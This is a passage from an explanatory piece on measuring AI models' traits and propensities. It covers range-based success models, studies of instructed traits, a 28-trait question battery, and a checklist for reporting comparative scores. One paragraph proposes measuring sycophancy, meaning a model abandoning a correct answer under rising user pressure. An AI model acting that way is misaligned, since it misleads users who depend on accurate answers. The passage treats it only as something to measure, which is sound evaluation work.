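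Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues used results from school and reasoning tests and had language models estimate how the whole world would do. They checked the method by giving the models one subgroup's success rate on a question and asking for the rate among everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning questions, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's own rate. On an international test of mathematics and science, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated less well with the true rates (about 0.5 to 0.7) than the subgroups' own rates did (about 0.83), so the adjustment seems to have made things worse there.

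The estimate of B was about 32 for tasks that are hard because of their length, 5 for knowledge, and close to 1 for comprehension. This means that more people fail at higher levels of length, but hardly any more fail at higher levels of comprehension. For social understanding, people seemed to do better at higher levels, probably because there were too few hard questions.

### Can a trait have a scale like this?

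More ability is nearly always better, but a trait can be too strong or too weak. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question a range of trait levels at which a model should succeed. If θ is the model's level and the range runs from l to u,

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), a controls how sharply success falls outside the range, and A makes the highest probability equal to 1. At either end of the range, the model succeeds about half the time.

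One example is a preference for red. A model has to choose the pot with more money, and the red pot contains $100. If the blue pot contains $101, even a slight preference for red can lead to the wrong choice, but if it contains $200, only a strong preference will. The model's pattern of mistakes therefore shows how strong its preference is, on a scale from −3 to 3, without comparison with other models.

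Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and the tendency to answer without knowing. They instructed 12 models to show each trait at seven levels. In most cases, the measured level had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the instructed level. Exceptions included GPT-4o on introversion (0.60).

Predicting success on ordinary tasks is a harder test, and the traits helped only a little. The researchers trained a program to predict which questions a model would answer correctly from the demands of each question, then added the questions' ranges for three of the traits. On benchmarks left out of its training, this raised the program's chance of ranking a success above a failure by an average of 1.9 percentage points, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. On new questions from benchmarks used in training, it made almost no difference.

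*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) expands the list to 28 traits, including agreeableness, altruism and conformity, but not warmth or sycophancy. One language model wrote 8,376 questions with intended ranges, and another estimated the ranges without seeing them. The two sets of ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of questions and were within one level at both ends on 83.2%. That is only moderate agreement on a seven-level scale, and both models worked from the same definitions. Romero and colleagues point out that there are no correct ranges to compare with, and they haven't yet used the questions to measure a model.

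This method needs questions with a right answer that the trait can lead a model to miss, as some forms of sycophancy do. A researcher could start with a correct answer and increase the pressure on the model to abandon it, from a polite doubt to repeated insistence to a claim of professional expertise. The model's score would be the level of pressure at which it gives in half the time. This score has a clear meaning and doesn't depend on other models, but the researcher would have to check that each step is harder to resist than the last.

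Warmth fits less well, because a cold reply to a grieving user may contain no mistake. Comparing models with people might work better. Researchers could collect replies to the same messages from several hundred people and report the percentage whose replies were less warm than the model's. People's manners probably change more slowly than chatbots do, so this could reveal a change shared by all the models. But the result would depend on whether the replies came from friends, counsellors or customer-service staff. If every chatbot sounded warmer than nearly everyone in the sample, the scale would barely distinguish the chatbots.

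### What to publish with a comparative score

Reports on new models often leave out where their comparison scores came from. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models. Only eight used one setup to rerun all the models they compared, and 22 copied some or all of the scores from other reports. Readers who can't tell which scores were copied may mistake a difference in test procedures for a difference between models.

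A report of comparative trait scores should state:

- The pool: every model with its exact version, or the full list of traits if the traits compete with each other.
- The dates on which the models wrote their replies and the judges compared them.
- The judge: its version, its exact instructions, how it handled ties, and whether it was also a competitor.
- The prompts, and how the researchers chose them. If other models' failures influenced the choice, the report should say so.
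- The raw results: wins, losses and ties for every pair, ideally for each prompt. Anyone can then fit the scores again with a different pool.
- The anchors: which models or replies stayed the same, where to find them, and how far each one moved. An average shift could hide the kind of disagreement in the example with 20 and 80 points.
- A test that leaves out each model in turn, with random removals for comparison. If models also act as judges, the report should remove them separately in each role.

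The result of the last test can be reported in one sentence, for example, "Model A leads model B by 40 points in warmth, with a margin of error of 15, and the lead stays between 22 and 51 points whichever other model is left out of the pool."
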